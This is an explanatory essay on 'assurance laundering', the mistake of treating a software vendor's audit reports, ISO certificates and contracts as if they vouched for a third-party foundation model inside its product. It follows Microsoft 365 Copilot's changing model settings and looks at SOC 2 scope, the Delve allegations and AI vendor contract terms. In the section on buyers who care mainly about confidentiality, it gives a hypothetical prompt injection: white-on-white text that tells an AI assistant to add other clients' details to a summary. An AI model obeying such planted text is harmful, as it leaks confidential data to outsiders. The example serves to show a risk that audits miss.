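# Assurance Laundering: When Trusted Business Software Contains Another Company's AI Model

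## How foundation models get inside business software

Assurance laundering is the mistake of treating assurance that a software company earned for its own systems as if it covered another company's AI model, which nobody examined when granting the assurance. Opportunities for this mistake are now common because makers of word processors, customer databases and help-desk tools build features on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that other companies build products on. Many of these software makers rent or download the model instead of training one. The organisation that buys the software usually knows the vendor well. It may have used the vendor's products for twenty years, and it has a contract and audit certificates, but that experience and those documents may not apply to the model.

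People disagree about what a buyer should do when a vendor's software contains another company's model. Some hold that the vendor's certificates and contracts do not cover the model at all. Others think a buyer can reasonably leave the model to a competent vendor. Some want vendors to list the model as a component of the product, while others would rather test the finished product in use. All four views depend on who makes the model, who runs it, and whose contract applies.

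### From model provider to buyer

Four parties matter most. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the foundation model. A cloud host owns the data centres where the model runs. The vendor builds and sells the finished software, and the buyer is the organisation that purchases and uses it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's work with AI. They describe a network rather than a chain because one company can hold several positions at once. Microsoft, for instance, sells office software, runs a cloud and develops models. The researchers mapped links among about 9,700 organisations using public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026, and they warn that the map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals. A buyer who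 tries to trace a supplier through press releases faces the same limit.

The simplest way for a vendor to add a model is to call the provider's own service. When a user types a question into a contract-management program, for example, the program adds the vendor's instructions and relevant passages from the user's files, then sends everything over the internet to the provider's servers. The model generates an answer there, and the program may filter or check the text before displaying it. The vendor never has a copy of the model and controls only what it adds around it, the *vendor's layer*: instructions, document retrieval, filters, checks and sometimes fine-tuning (further training on examples the vendor chose).

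A vendor can also run the model on a cloud host. With Azure OpenAI, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure servers. ChangePilot's *OpenAI as a Copilot subprocessor* explains that OpenAI therefore never handles the customer's data. But the cloud company that bills for a model does not always run it. Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Foundry platform. According to a Microsoft Learn page, Anthropic processes the prompts on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the programming interface.

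Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A vendor can download these open weights, fine-tune them, and run the result on its own servers or pay a specialist host to run it. The original provider then sees no customer data, so it has no reason to appear among the vendor's *subprocessors*, the companies that handle customer data for the vendor under contract. Its training still shaped much of the product's behaviour.

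The vendor can also buy a finished feature from another vendor that built it in one of these ways. A payroll company might license a chat assistant from a small specialist. The assistant calls a model provider's service, which runs in a rented data centre. The buyer has a contract only with the payroll company. The law firm Loeb & Loeb advises clients in this position to find out where accountability stops. In *60 seconds on tech sourcing key considerations for multivendor AI solutions* (2026), the firm warns that the main contractor often cannot pass strict data, compliance and audit duties on to the model providers it depends on.

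*Vendor due diligence* is the general name for the checks a buyer makes on a supplier before and during a contract. A central document is the *SOC 2 report*, an auditor's report on a service company's controls over security and related matters, within a stated scope. For a Type II report, the auditor tests whether particular controls worked throughout a period, as NHIMG's *What does SOC 2 Type II actually tell you* explains. These controls generally do not cover the quality of a model's answers. Some buyers also ask for a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. For models, the version also matters. A *pinned version* is a fixed, dated release of a model, while a general name always points to the latest release. If a vendor uses the general name, the model behind its product can change without any change to the vendor's own code.

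### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and related programs, combines several of these arrangements. Microsoft publishes enough notices about it for an outsider to follow the changes by date.

Copilot began with OpenAI's models, which Microsoft ran in Azure. In September 2025 Microsoft added Claude as an option in Copilot, but customers had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own commercial terms. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's statement from the time that its customer agreements and its commitments on data residency, audit and compliance, service levels and copyright did not apply to the use of Anthropic's services.

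Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor on 7 January 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Product Terms, Data Protection Addendum and copyright commitment applied to Claude in Copilot from that date. Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers, but left it off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries and the United Kingdom. Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, reported that the data left Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mainly in the United States. A request typed into Microsoft's software could therefore reach the machines of a direct competitor in cloud computing, under a contract that named neither Amazon nor Google as the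 buyer's supplier.

Microsoft requires a company to meet baseline controls for security, privacy and compliance and to accept contractual oversight before it can become a subprocessor, and monitors it afterwards. Microsoft's public description of this process doesn't mention any test of what a model generates. According to the same page, Copilot's Researcher tool can draft a report with one model and then use a second model to improve it, so a single answer may depend on two providers.

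The regional rule became harder to follow in the spring of 2026, when Microsoft created a separate setting for the EU, EFTA and the UK that allowed Claude in Copilot only within the Office programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, the setting is on by default for tenants (customer organisations' accounts) created after 25 March 2026. Administrators of older tenants must look up their default in the Message Center, where Microsoft posts its notices. A copy of one such notice, itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, gives 4 May as the starting date for Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. Processing would take place outside the EU Data Boundary, although Microsoft promised to store no customer data there. *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, by the Spanish IT firm Everywan, notes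 that two neighbouring companies with identical subscriptions could have different defaults because one had signed up in February and the other in April.

Microsoft's notices from these months do not all agree:

- **Word.** In Microsoft's *Anthropic models available when editing Word documents* (2026), dated 30 April, the company promised Claude in Word by late May and described it as off in the EU, EFTA and the UK until an administrator enabled it. The notice about the Office programs had put Word in the summer and the setting on. The two notices may refer to different switches on the same settings page, but an administrator who read both could not have told which default to expect.
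- **Copilot Chat.** An early version of a March notice, which survives in PUPUWEB's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), ruled out access for users in the EU, EFTA and the UK. In the updated text, which itelio's *Anthropic Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces, the model is merely off by default there and administrators can opt in.
- **The Office setting itself.** Microsoft describes it as separate from the general Anthropic setting. On the same page it warns that without Anthropic as an enabled subprocessor, access to Claude is no longer available. Everywan read both statements and declined to conclude that European customers' documents were leaving the region.

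Microsoft next announced, in its 9 July notice *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), that it would offer models OpenAI runs on its own infrastructure, beginning with GPT-5.6. The setting was off at first and switched on automatically on 24 July for eligible customers whose administrators had not refused. Microsoft also offered GPT-5.6 through Azure OpenAI, so the same model can reach a user by two routes. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, found it unclear how Copilot's menu would distinguish them. The route matters for compliance because, by ChangePilot's account, the infrastructure OpenAI runs lacks several certifications, including FedRAMP High (for US government data), PCI DSS (for payment cards) and HITRUST (widely used in health care).

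For some of Anthropic's more advanced models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Microsoft classes Anthropic as an independent data processor rather than a subprocessor. Buyers who use them are therefore subject to Anthropic's terms, roughly as every Claude user in Copilot was in September 2025. Anthropic keeps most of these models' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days and, according to Everywan, can keep material its classifiers flag for up to two years. In every region, these models are off until an administrator turns them on.

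In November 2026 Microsoft moved to end the European exception. On 5 November Lamanna (2026), the executive in charge of Copilot, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude's processing would come inside the boundary by the end of the year. He still described Claude as off by default in the EU and EFTA, but that was out of date within days. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that on 9 December Microsoft will enable Claude for all users in EU and EFTA tenants whose administrators never made a choice. It will stay off where administrators explicitly refused it. The option that limits Claude to the Office programs disappears the same day, and erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) notes that tenants using it will move to "All users"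 unless an administrator intervenes. The UK default changes on the same date, but according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, Anthropic processes UK data in the United States.

On 5 December 2026, four days before that change, the defaults stand as follows for commercial customers:

| Models in Copilot | Most other regions | EU and EFTA | UK |
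|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with Anthropic as subprocessor | On since January 2026 | Off; on from 9 December if the administrator has made no choice | Off; on from 9 December if the administrator has made no choice |
| Claude in the Office programs only | No separate setting | On for tenants created after 25 March 2026; varies for older ones; option ends 9 December | As in the EU and EFTA |
| Claude models with data retention | Off | Off | Off |
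| Models that OpenAI runs itself | On since 24 July for eligible customers | On since 24 July for eligible customers, inside the EU Data Boundary | On since 24 July for eligible customers |

Under Microsoft's published defaults, a firm in Madrid that opened its account in April 2026 and has never visited the settings page would have had Claude in Excel and PowerPoint since May, and would get it throughout Copilot on 9 December. Nobody at the firm would have chosen either change. If the firm's due diligence file dates from the purchase, it would describe the product as it was before these changes.

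### What counts as assurance laundering

The phrase "assurance laundering" has no established use in auditing, procurement or AI governance. The closest term is "evidence laundering". *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), a paper on how organisations can rely on each other's AI agents, uses it to describe a compromised system that issues false evidence in a correctly signed envelope. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) discusses an older worry, connected with "ethics washing", that people might use an assurance process to legitimise an unethical project. Both involve something false or a motive to deceive, but assurance laundering can happen when the certificate is genuine and the vendor is honest, because the buyer assumes the certificate covers more than it does.

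Four conditions define it, and all four must hold:

1. An assurance exists. It may be an audit report, a certificate, a contractual promise or simply a long record of good service.
2. The model lies outside the scope of that assurance.
3. The buyer treats the model as covered.
4. No other evidence fills the gap.

Scope in the second condition means both which system was examined and which property it was examined for. In October 2025, a Copilot buyer who assumed that Microsoft's data protection terms applied to Claude was wrong about the system, because Microsoft had excluded Claude in writing. By the end of January 2026, the contract had changed and the assumption was correct. A buyer who then took those terms as a sign that Claude would summarise a lease accurately would be wrong about the property. The terms cover data handling, not accuracy, so the second condition would hold again. If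 ChangePilot's list is right, a health insurer that relies on a HITRUST certificate for Azure while its staff use models on OpenAI's own servers is also wrong about the system.

The third condition concerns what the buyer believes or does. A buyer who knows that the certificate doesn't cover the model, and accepts the risk for a low-stakes use such as drafting party invitations, is not laundering assurance. Vendors can also prevent the mistake by not extending an assurance to a model it doesn't cover. Microsoft did this when it kept Claude out of its US government clouds, saying that Anthropic's models had no FedRAMP certification. It did not offer its own standing with the government as a substitute.

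A buyer is therefore justified in relying on a vendor when the assurance covers the model for the property in question, or when other evidence fills the gap, such as the vendor's own test results for the finished feature, an audit of the model provider, or a trial on the buyer's own documents. This evidence need not be complete, but it must be relevant to the buyer's claim, and a stricter claim needs more of it.

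Most of the disagreement is over the fourth condition. A buyer may know nothing about Claude except that Microsoft chose it, put its own name on the product and accepted some contractual responsibility for the result. That is some evidence, since a company with so many customers has a lot to lose from a bad choice, but it is indirect. The buyer has to infer that Microsoft tested the model for the buyer's sort of work and would have rejected it if it had done badly. In many cases, whether someone sees reasonable trust or laundering depends on how strong they find that inference.

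## The case that the vendor's assurances do not reach the model

Some auditors and security specialists find that inference too weak to rely on. They ask what someone examined before signing the vendor's documents, which is usually a set of security controls at the vendor. If nobody examined whether the model invents figures or gives harmful advice, the documents give the buyer no reason to believe that it doesn't, even if the vendor is honest.

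Franki Hackett of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton made the point at a conference run by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. According to ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), she warned that some users feel safe because they follow ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and buy from Microsoft. She said the important thing is how users implement the model in their own environment. Christopher Thomas of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, agreed. He said organisations used to work directly with the provider of a system, but they can do little to interrogate a foundation model and so need to trust more. That helps explain why buyers rely on the vendor's assurance documents, but it doesn't change what those documents cover.

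In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer wrote that several of the bank's suppliers had suffered security incidents over the previous three years and that the bank had had to isolate some of them (Opet, 2025). He objected to "opaque fourth-party vendor dependencies", meaning reliance on its suppliers' own suppliers, and asked for continuous evidence that controls work instead of annual compliance checks. A model provider behind a vendor's product is such a fourth party. Opet also named AI among the services that amplify the risk, but he was writing about attackers and stolen access tokens and did not discuss a model that works as designed and gives a wrong answer. Extending his complaint to model behaviour requires examining what the audits and certificates test.

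### What a SOC 2 report tests

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses which others to add. The vendor then describes its system and lists the controls it uses to meet the criteria, and the auditor tests those controls. If one control requires a manager to approve each new employee's access to customer data, the auditor might pick 25 new employees and look for the approvals.

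Processing integrity is the category closest to covering the quality of a model's answers. It covers whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, judged against the vendor's own objectives. If a vendor included this category and wrote a control requiring an employee to check fifty AI-generated summaries a month, the auditor would confirm that the checks took place. The buyer would not learn how many summaries were wrong unless the control included an error limit. State of AI, an unsigned website, also says that auditors examine sampling procedures rather than accuracy, and that model safety is outside the scope of a SOC 2 report. The site has little authority, but its first point follows from how the audit works.

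The audit may also leave out the supplier's controls. In the AICPA's terms, a supplier is a *subservice organisation* if the vendor needs the supplier's controls, together with its own, to meet the criteria. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor also tests the supplier's relevant controls, and the supplier's management has to sign a statement about them. Under the *carve-out method*, the vendor names the service it gets from the supplier, but the auditor doesn't test the supplier's controls. The inclusive method requires the supplier's cooperation, which a small software company is unlikely to get from OpenAI, so a buyer should expect a carve-out.

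A report with a carve-out lists the controls that the vendor assumed the supplier operates, such as encryption of stored prompts. The auditor's conclusion depends on these controls, but the auditor did not check them. The report also lists controls the vendor expects the buyer to operate, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. For an AI feature, these could include having a person check each answer before anyone acts on it. A buyer who doesn't read the report may then be responsible for checking the answers while believing the auditor has already done that job.

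A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no model provider to carve out, so the model may not appear in the report. The auditor can test who has access to those servers, but the model was trained somewhere else, perhaps years earlier.

When a vendor's SOC 2 report carves out the model provider, a diligent buyer can ask for the provider's own report. OpenAI has one, and according to State of AI it covered the company's API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT for the first half of 2025. Such a report can support a belief that OpenAI restricts access to stored prompts. But it reports on controls, so even a buyer who checks every supplier gets better evidence about security and hardly any about the model's answers.

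The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. According to Tevora, a security consultancy, the current criteria date from 2017, and the "points of focus" that explain them were revised in 2022. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that an October 2026 draft adds points of focus on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. In November it also proposed changing the criteria for how vendors describe their systems, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). KPMG has been offering a webcast to help auditors and vendors work out when AI is relevant to a SOC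 examination.

The new criteria would narrow the gap but not close it. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a vendor's controls must meet the criteria but need not address every point of focus. A vendor whose model performs badly could also have a sound control for monitoring it, as long as somebody reads the results and follows the procedure.

The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to launch what the partners call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) reports that the offer combines a SOC 2 examination with the underwriting company's own standard for AI agents. A buyer who holds only an ordinary SOC 2 report should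 not assume that it includes what the AICPA now sells as an addition, although the partners have a commercial reason to say that the older report leaves something out.

### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for *management systems*, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers developing, providing or using AI. The company defines the scope, which appears on the certificate and may be one product, one office or the whole business. A certificate for "hosting and support of the payroll platform" may not cover an assistant that the vendor added last spring. The company also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the standard's reference controls it uses and explains why it left out the rest.

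ISO 27001 requires a company to manage the security risks that come with its suppliers. A vendor might therefore check how a model provider stores prompts and who can read them, but the standard gives it no reason to check whether the model can add up an invoice.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to covering the model. A certified company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and the reference controls include verifying and validating those systems and managing AI suppliers. However, the standard sets no minimum accuracy and lists no tests that a model must pass. The company chooses its own measures and criteria, and the auditor checks that it has a process and follows it. Two vendors could hold the same certificate even if one accepts one wrong answer in a thousand and the other accepts one in twenty. The certificate is still useful because a certified vendor ought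 to have test records, which a buyer can ask for.

The standard-setters make the same distinction between a company's management and its products. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organisations that certify management systems, requires them to bar clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that might suggest the product conforms.

Even a certificate for the model itself might not cover how the model behaves in a vendor's product. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, cites a comment by the Center for Democracy and Technology that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular contexts. A vendor's instructions and document retrieval are part of that context, and a certifier who tested the model alone would not have seen them.

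### Where a question about answers falls through

Vendor due diligence usually begins with a security questionnaire. The buyer then assigns the vendor a risk tier, which determines how closely anyone looks. For the higher tiers, someone reviews the vendor's SOC 2 report, and the buyer repeats the process each year. But Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes buyers who demand the report, receive it and move on. It argues that they should ask, "Does this vendor actually do what their SOC 2 claims?" For an AI feature, even that question is too narrow, because the SOC 2 report probably does not cover the feature's answers.

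A company might buy help-desk software that drafts replies to customers using only the company's public web pages, and someone there might ask how often the drafts promise refunds the company doesn't give. The standard questionnaire asks about encryption, staff vetting and backups, so it has no obvious place for this question. If the buyer adds it, the vendor can reply that it uses a leading model and has a responsible AI policy. Because the software handles little confidential data, the buyer rates it low risk and nobody reads the vendor's audit report closely. A closer reader would look for exceptions, which are controls that failed the auditor's tests, and a wrong promise about refunds is not one. At the annual renewal, the buyer compares the new report with the old one, although the vendor may have changed models in between. The security team that runs these checks may know nothing about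 refunds, and the customer service team may assume that security's approval settles the question.

Vendors check their own suppliers in much the same way. Giordano's *What auditors are testing in 2026 that they weren't in 2024* (2026) reports that until 2024 most clients addressed the SOC 2 criteria on risk mitigation, which include oversight of suppliers, with a vendor list and a screenshot of an annual review meeting. Three of the five auditors his consultancy works with now test a sample instead. Qadar AI's *SOC 2 and AI*, a company blog, describes auditors asking for an inventory of AI tools, a risk assessment of the more important providers, and rules on what data employees may enter. It adds that auditors often find AI providers with access to customer data missing from the inventory. These checks are better than a screenshot, but they concern the data that goes into a model, and the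 help-desk buyer was asking about the model's output.

### Five assurances and a taxi receipt

Suppose a vendor sells expense software to a firm of 300 people. The vendor adds an assistant, built on another company's model, that reads receipts, compares them with the firm's rules and drafts a note to the employee's manager. Marta, a sales representative, pays €42 for a taxi to the airport in the morning and €42 for another one home in the evening. The assistant flags the second receipt as a duplicate and drafts a note suggesting that she claimed the same fare twice. Her manager rejects the claim and starts to watch her expenses.

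The vendor gave the firm five assurances before the sale:

| Assurance | What it covers | Does it bear on the false note? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Outsiders cannot read receipts in storage or on the way to the server | No |
| Access control | Only authorised people and programs can open or change claims | Not on whether the note is right, though it limits the damage if the assistant cannot reject claims itself |
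| Uptime | The service is available 99.9% of the time | No |
| No training on customer data | Neither the vendor nor the model provider trains models on the firm's receipts | No |
| Responsible AI policy | The vendor's principles for using AI | Only if it commits the vendor to testing such notes and the vendor shares the results |

All five can be true on the day Marta's manager reads the note. The policy is the easiest to misread, because its title suggests that it covers this sort of error. A promise of "accurate and fair AI" gives the firm nothing to check. If the vendor instead tested duplicate detection on 2,000 receipts before every change of model and gave customers the error rate, the firm would have evidence about the feature itself. If the rate was acceptable and the receipts resembled its own, the firm could rely on the assistant for this task without assurance laundering, because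 its trust would rest on the error rate, which the vendor could supply without holding any certificates.

### Delve and LiteLLM

The argument so far assumes the certificates are genuine. In March 2026 an anonymous author questioned whether that was true of certificates held by customers of Delve, an American start-up whose software collects evidence for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other compliance work. Delve promised to get companies certified in days, and one of its founders said in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

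In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, wrote the auditors' conclusions, and relied on audit firms that signed without checking. DeepDelver described working for one of the company's customers and comparing notes with people at others, and drew the evidence from using the software and from a leaked set of reports. By this account, a new customer could publish a full "trust page" of security measures before doing any compliance work, and the author's employer had a page that listed a penetration test it never carried out. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. If so, the reports could not have covered the whole period, as a Type II report must. Corporate Compliance Insights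 repeats the claim that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical.

Delve denied faking evidence, saying that independent auditors issue the reports and that its documents are templates for customers to complete. Delve and its early backer Y Combinator parted ways in April, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news site. Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits. Its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted poor quality but not fraud, saying that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

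The AICPA has tightened its oversight of SOC 2 work without naming Delve or any other company. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that an audit firm breaches professional standards if it ignores its clients' particular risks and produces identical reports, risk assessments and tests. Peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, may now compare about five SOC 2 engagements when they see warning signs. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, said that some firms lean "too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". This is not a finding against Delve, but it shows that the AICPA considers copied audits a real risk.

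LiteLLM had used Delve for two certifications. It makes a gateway, software that lets a program send requests to many companies' models, so it can sit between a vendor's product and the model inside. In late March 2026, LiteLLM's open-source version was carrying malware that steals login credentials. Within days, Digital Today, citing TechCrunch, reported that LiteLLM had dropped Delve. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that it would recertify with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM also paused releases and changed its release process, and it said the attack had not affected its cloud service or official Docker image (a packaged copy of the software). LiteLLM later told customers in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that a new report was ready.

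Nobody has shown that a better audit would have stopped the malware. The Delve allegations also describe a different fault from assurance laundering. If they are true, the reports were unreliable even about the controls they covered, whereas laundering can happen with a sound report if a buyer assumes it covers more than it does. A buyer who checks only that a report exists would miss both problems. Workplace Privacy Report, a blog by lawyers at Jackson Lewis, draws a lesson for companies that use SOC 2 reports in due diligence, whatever the outcome of the dispute. LiteLLM's new report may give its customers better grounds for trusting its security, but it gives them no new information about the answers from the models behind the gateway.

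### Buyers who care mainly about confidentiality

Many buyers could reply that they never wanted assurance about the model's answers. A law firm that buys software to search its own files may fear a leak most, and its lawyers will read whatever the search finds. SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates address that fear directly. The firm still has to check that the model provider is within their scope, or that a contract brings it in, as Microsoft's terms did for Claude in Copilot in January 2026. If so, the firm is relying on the documents only for what they cover, which is not assurance laundering.

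The concession is smaller than it looks, because confidentiality depends partly on how the model behaves. Suppose an opposing party sends the law firm a document containing white text on a white background that instructs any AI assistant to add details from other clients' files to its summary. A lawyer asks for a summary and forwards it to the client. If the model follows the hidden instruction and the lawyer misses the addition, the firm has disclosed confidential details, even though the encryption worked and every account was authorised. The AICPA's draft includes prompt manipulation among its new points of focus. Until new criteria take effect, a firm cannot assume that a clean SOC 2 report means the auditor tested for it.

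An ordinary break-in can also do more damage when an assistant has wide access. Opet gives the example of an AI calendar service with read-only access to corporate email. An attacker who compromised the service could read the same email. A buyer who cares only about secrecy therefore needs to know which files the assistant can open, and whether anyone has tested what the model does when a file contains instructions.

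## The case that trusting the vendor is reasonable

A buyer can accept that no auditor examined the model and still rely on the vendor. A company that buys a delivery van doesn't test the brake discs or find out who made them. It relies on the van's maker, which chose the discs, tested the finished vehicle and will face the claims if the brakes fail. Defenders of trust in the vendor think software can work the same way. In their view, the vendor's contract, legal duties and wish to keep customers protect the buyer, and a SOC 2 report adds little protection.

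### What the vendor can do that the buyer cannot

When an AI feature gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the model, the vendor's instructions, the retrieved documents or the buyer's own settings. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the "many hands" problem, in which blame passes between contributors until nobody bears it. A buyer with separate contracts for the model, the hosting and the software would have to prove whose part failed before anyone had to act, whereas a buyer whose vendor is responsible for the whole product only has to show that the product failed. Loeb & Loeb call this the "one-throat-to-choke" model and note that customers are used to it from ordinary subcontracting.

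The vendor also controls more of the system than the buyer does. A model contract addendum in Business Law Today (2024) requires the vendor to indemnify the buyer (cover certain claims and costs), partly because the buyer usually controls only its own use of the system and the data it enters. If a new model release reads invoices badly, the vendor can return to the old release or move to a competitor's model, and every customer benefits at once. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another.

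Vendors also see more errors than a single buyer does. Suppose an assistant misreads one contract in 2,000. A buyer that processes 100 contracts a month would see the error about once in twenty months and might take it for bad luck. A vendor whose customers process a million contracts a month would have about 500 cases a month to learn from, if it heard about them. A vendor that has promised not to look at customers' documents depends on complaints and its own tests to find these errors.

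Vendors' bargaining power varies more. Large enterprise customers can influence model providers, according to Hopkins and colleagues, and Microsoft brought Claude under its own data protection terms by making Anthropic a subprocessor. A ten-person start-up that pays for a model by credit card will probably get the provider's standard terms. Bargaining power is therefore a good reason to trust only some vendors.

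### What the contracts pass along

Contractual protections are strongest for personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that hires a subprocessor must bind it to the same data protection duties that the vendor owes the buyer, using what lawyers call a *flow-down clause*. If the subprocessor breaks those duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the buyer. The regulation has no equivalent rule for promises that a model's answers will be accurate. Even for data, Loeb & Loeb advise buyers to have the vendor forbid the model provider to train public models on the buyers' data. Otherwise, information disclosed to the vendor for a limited purpose could end up in a training set.

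Copyright is the next best covered risk. A model may reproduce protected text, and the owner may sue whoever used it. State of AI, the unsigned website, reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify customers for outputs as long as the customer complies with the safety filters. When a vendor rents the model, the vendor is the provider's customer, so the buyer also needs an indemnity from the vendor. A vendor that has switched off a filter may have lost its own protection without telling anyone.

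A copyright indemnity also does not cover other harms. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) deals separately with liability between vendor and customer, claims by outsiders, regulatory liability, and infringement through training data. A buyer told only that the vendor "indemnifies customers" should ask which of these the indemnity covers.

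A buyer's audit rights often cover the vendor but not the model provider. Loeb & Loeb suggest that, as a fallback, the vendor promise to make good-faith efforts to enforce its own audit rights against the provider, or to pass on the provider's reports and attestations. If those are SOC 2 reports, the buyer learns mostly about the provider's security.

The warranties matter most to the argument for a single accountable party. According to Loeb & Loeb, a vendor may promise that its own tool complies with the law but decline to promise the same for the model inside. It may also accept responsibility for errors from components it controls and disclaim those from the model. A buyer who signs such terms must still prove whose part failed, which the single contract was supposed to make unnecessary. An article in National Law Review warns that vendors may refuse to indemnify buyers for biased or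 inaccurate outputs, and suggests that buyers use such a refusal as leverage to negotiate for error detection or human review.

Figures on how common these terms are come from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for online business software (software as a service, or SaaS) in general:

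| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises compliance with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights to use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors indemnify customers against third-party intellectual property claims, so the large model providers' indemnities may not be typical. Liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI contracts, and a buyer who has accepted them for years has no special reason to object to one for AI. Warranties differ more, since AI vendors are less than half as likely as ordinary software vendors to warrant that a product does what its documentation describes.

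Mack does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample or the size of the caps, and State of AI dates the figures to March 2025. Some of the AI vendors may also sell their own models. TermScout leaves AI-specific clauses out of its fairness scores because the market has not settled on benchmarks for them, according to its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*.

### A missed deadline

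Suppose a building-supplies distributor pays $200,000 a year for contract-management software whose assistant runs on another company's model. The assistant summarises a supply agreement but omits the clause that renews it for a year unless the distributor cancels by 30 September. Nobody cancels, so the distributor has to take insulation it cannot sell and loses $5 million.

The vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, so the distributor can recover at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss, and bears the other $4.8 million. State of AI gives twelve months' fees as the typical cap, and National Law Review describes caps tied to fees, with multipliers for more sensitive matters.

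The distributor might not recover even the 4%. If the vendor never warranted that summaries would be complete, it may not have broken the contract. According to Mondaq, many AI vendors also exclude liability for indirect and consequential losses, and the vendor could argue that the unsold insulation is such a loss. In Mondaq's example, a service company's AI-generated work included an unsupported claim of regulatory compliance. When its client incurred penalties, the service company had to bear all the costs under the AI vendor's terms.

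The distributor could recover more if a loss of the same size came from a data breach or a copyright claim. According to State of AI, the usual SaaS contract raises the cap to two or three times annual fees for a data breach and puts no cap on the indemnity for intellectual property. The distributor could then recover up to $600,000, or 12%, of a $5 million loss from a breach, and all of a $5 million copyright claim if the vendor had the money. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, recommends also exempting harm from AI outputs from the general cap, according to the same site. A distributor with that term could claim its full loss.

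### Who is responsible in law

A contract divides losses between the parties that signed it. Legislators and regulators can give either party duties that the contract does not remove.

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*). *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, applies this definition to a company that builds another firm's model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand. That company is the chatbot's provider, even if it reaches the model over the internet. The model's maker has separate duties for the model itself. Those duties do not transfer to a vendor that fine-tunes the model modestly, and the indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used for the original training.

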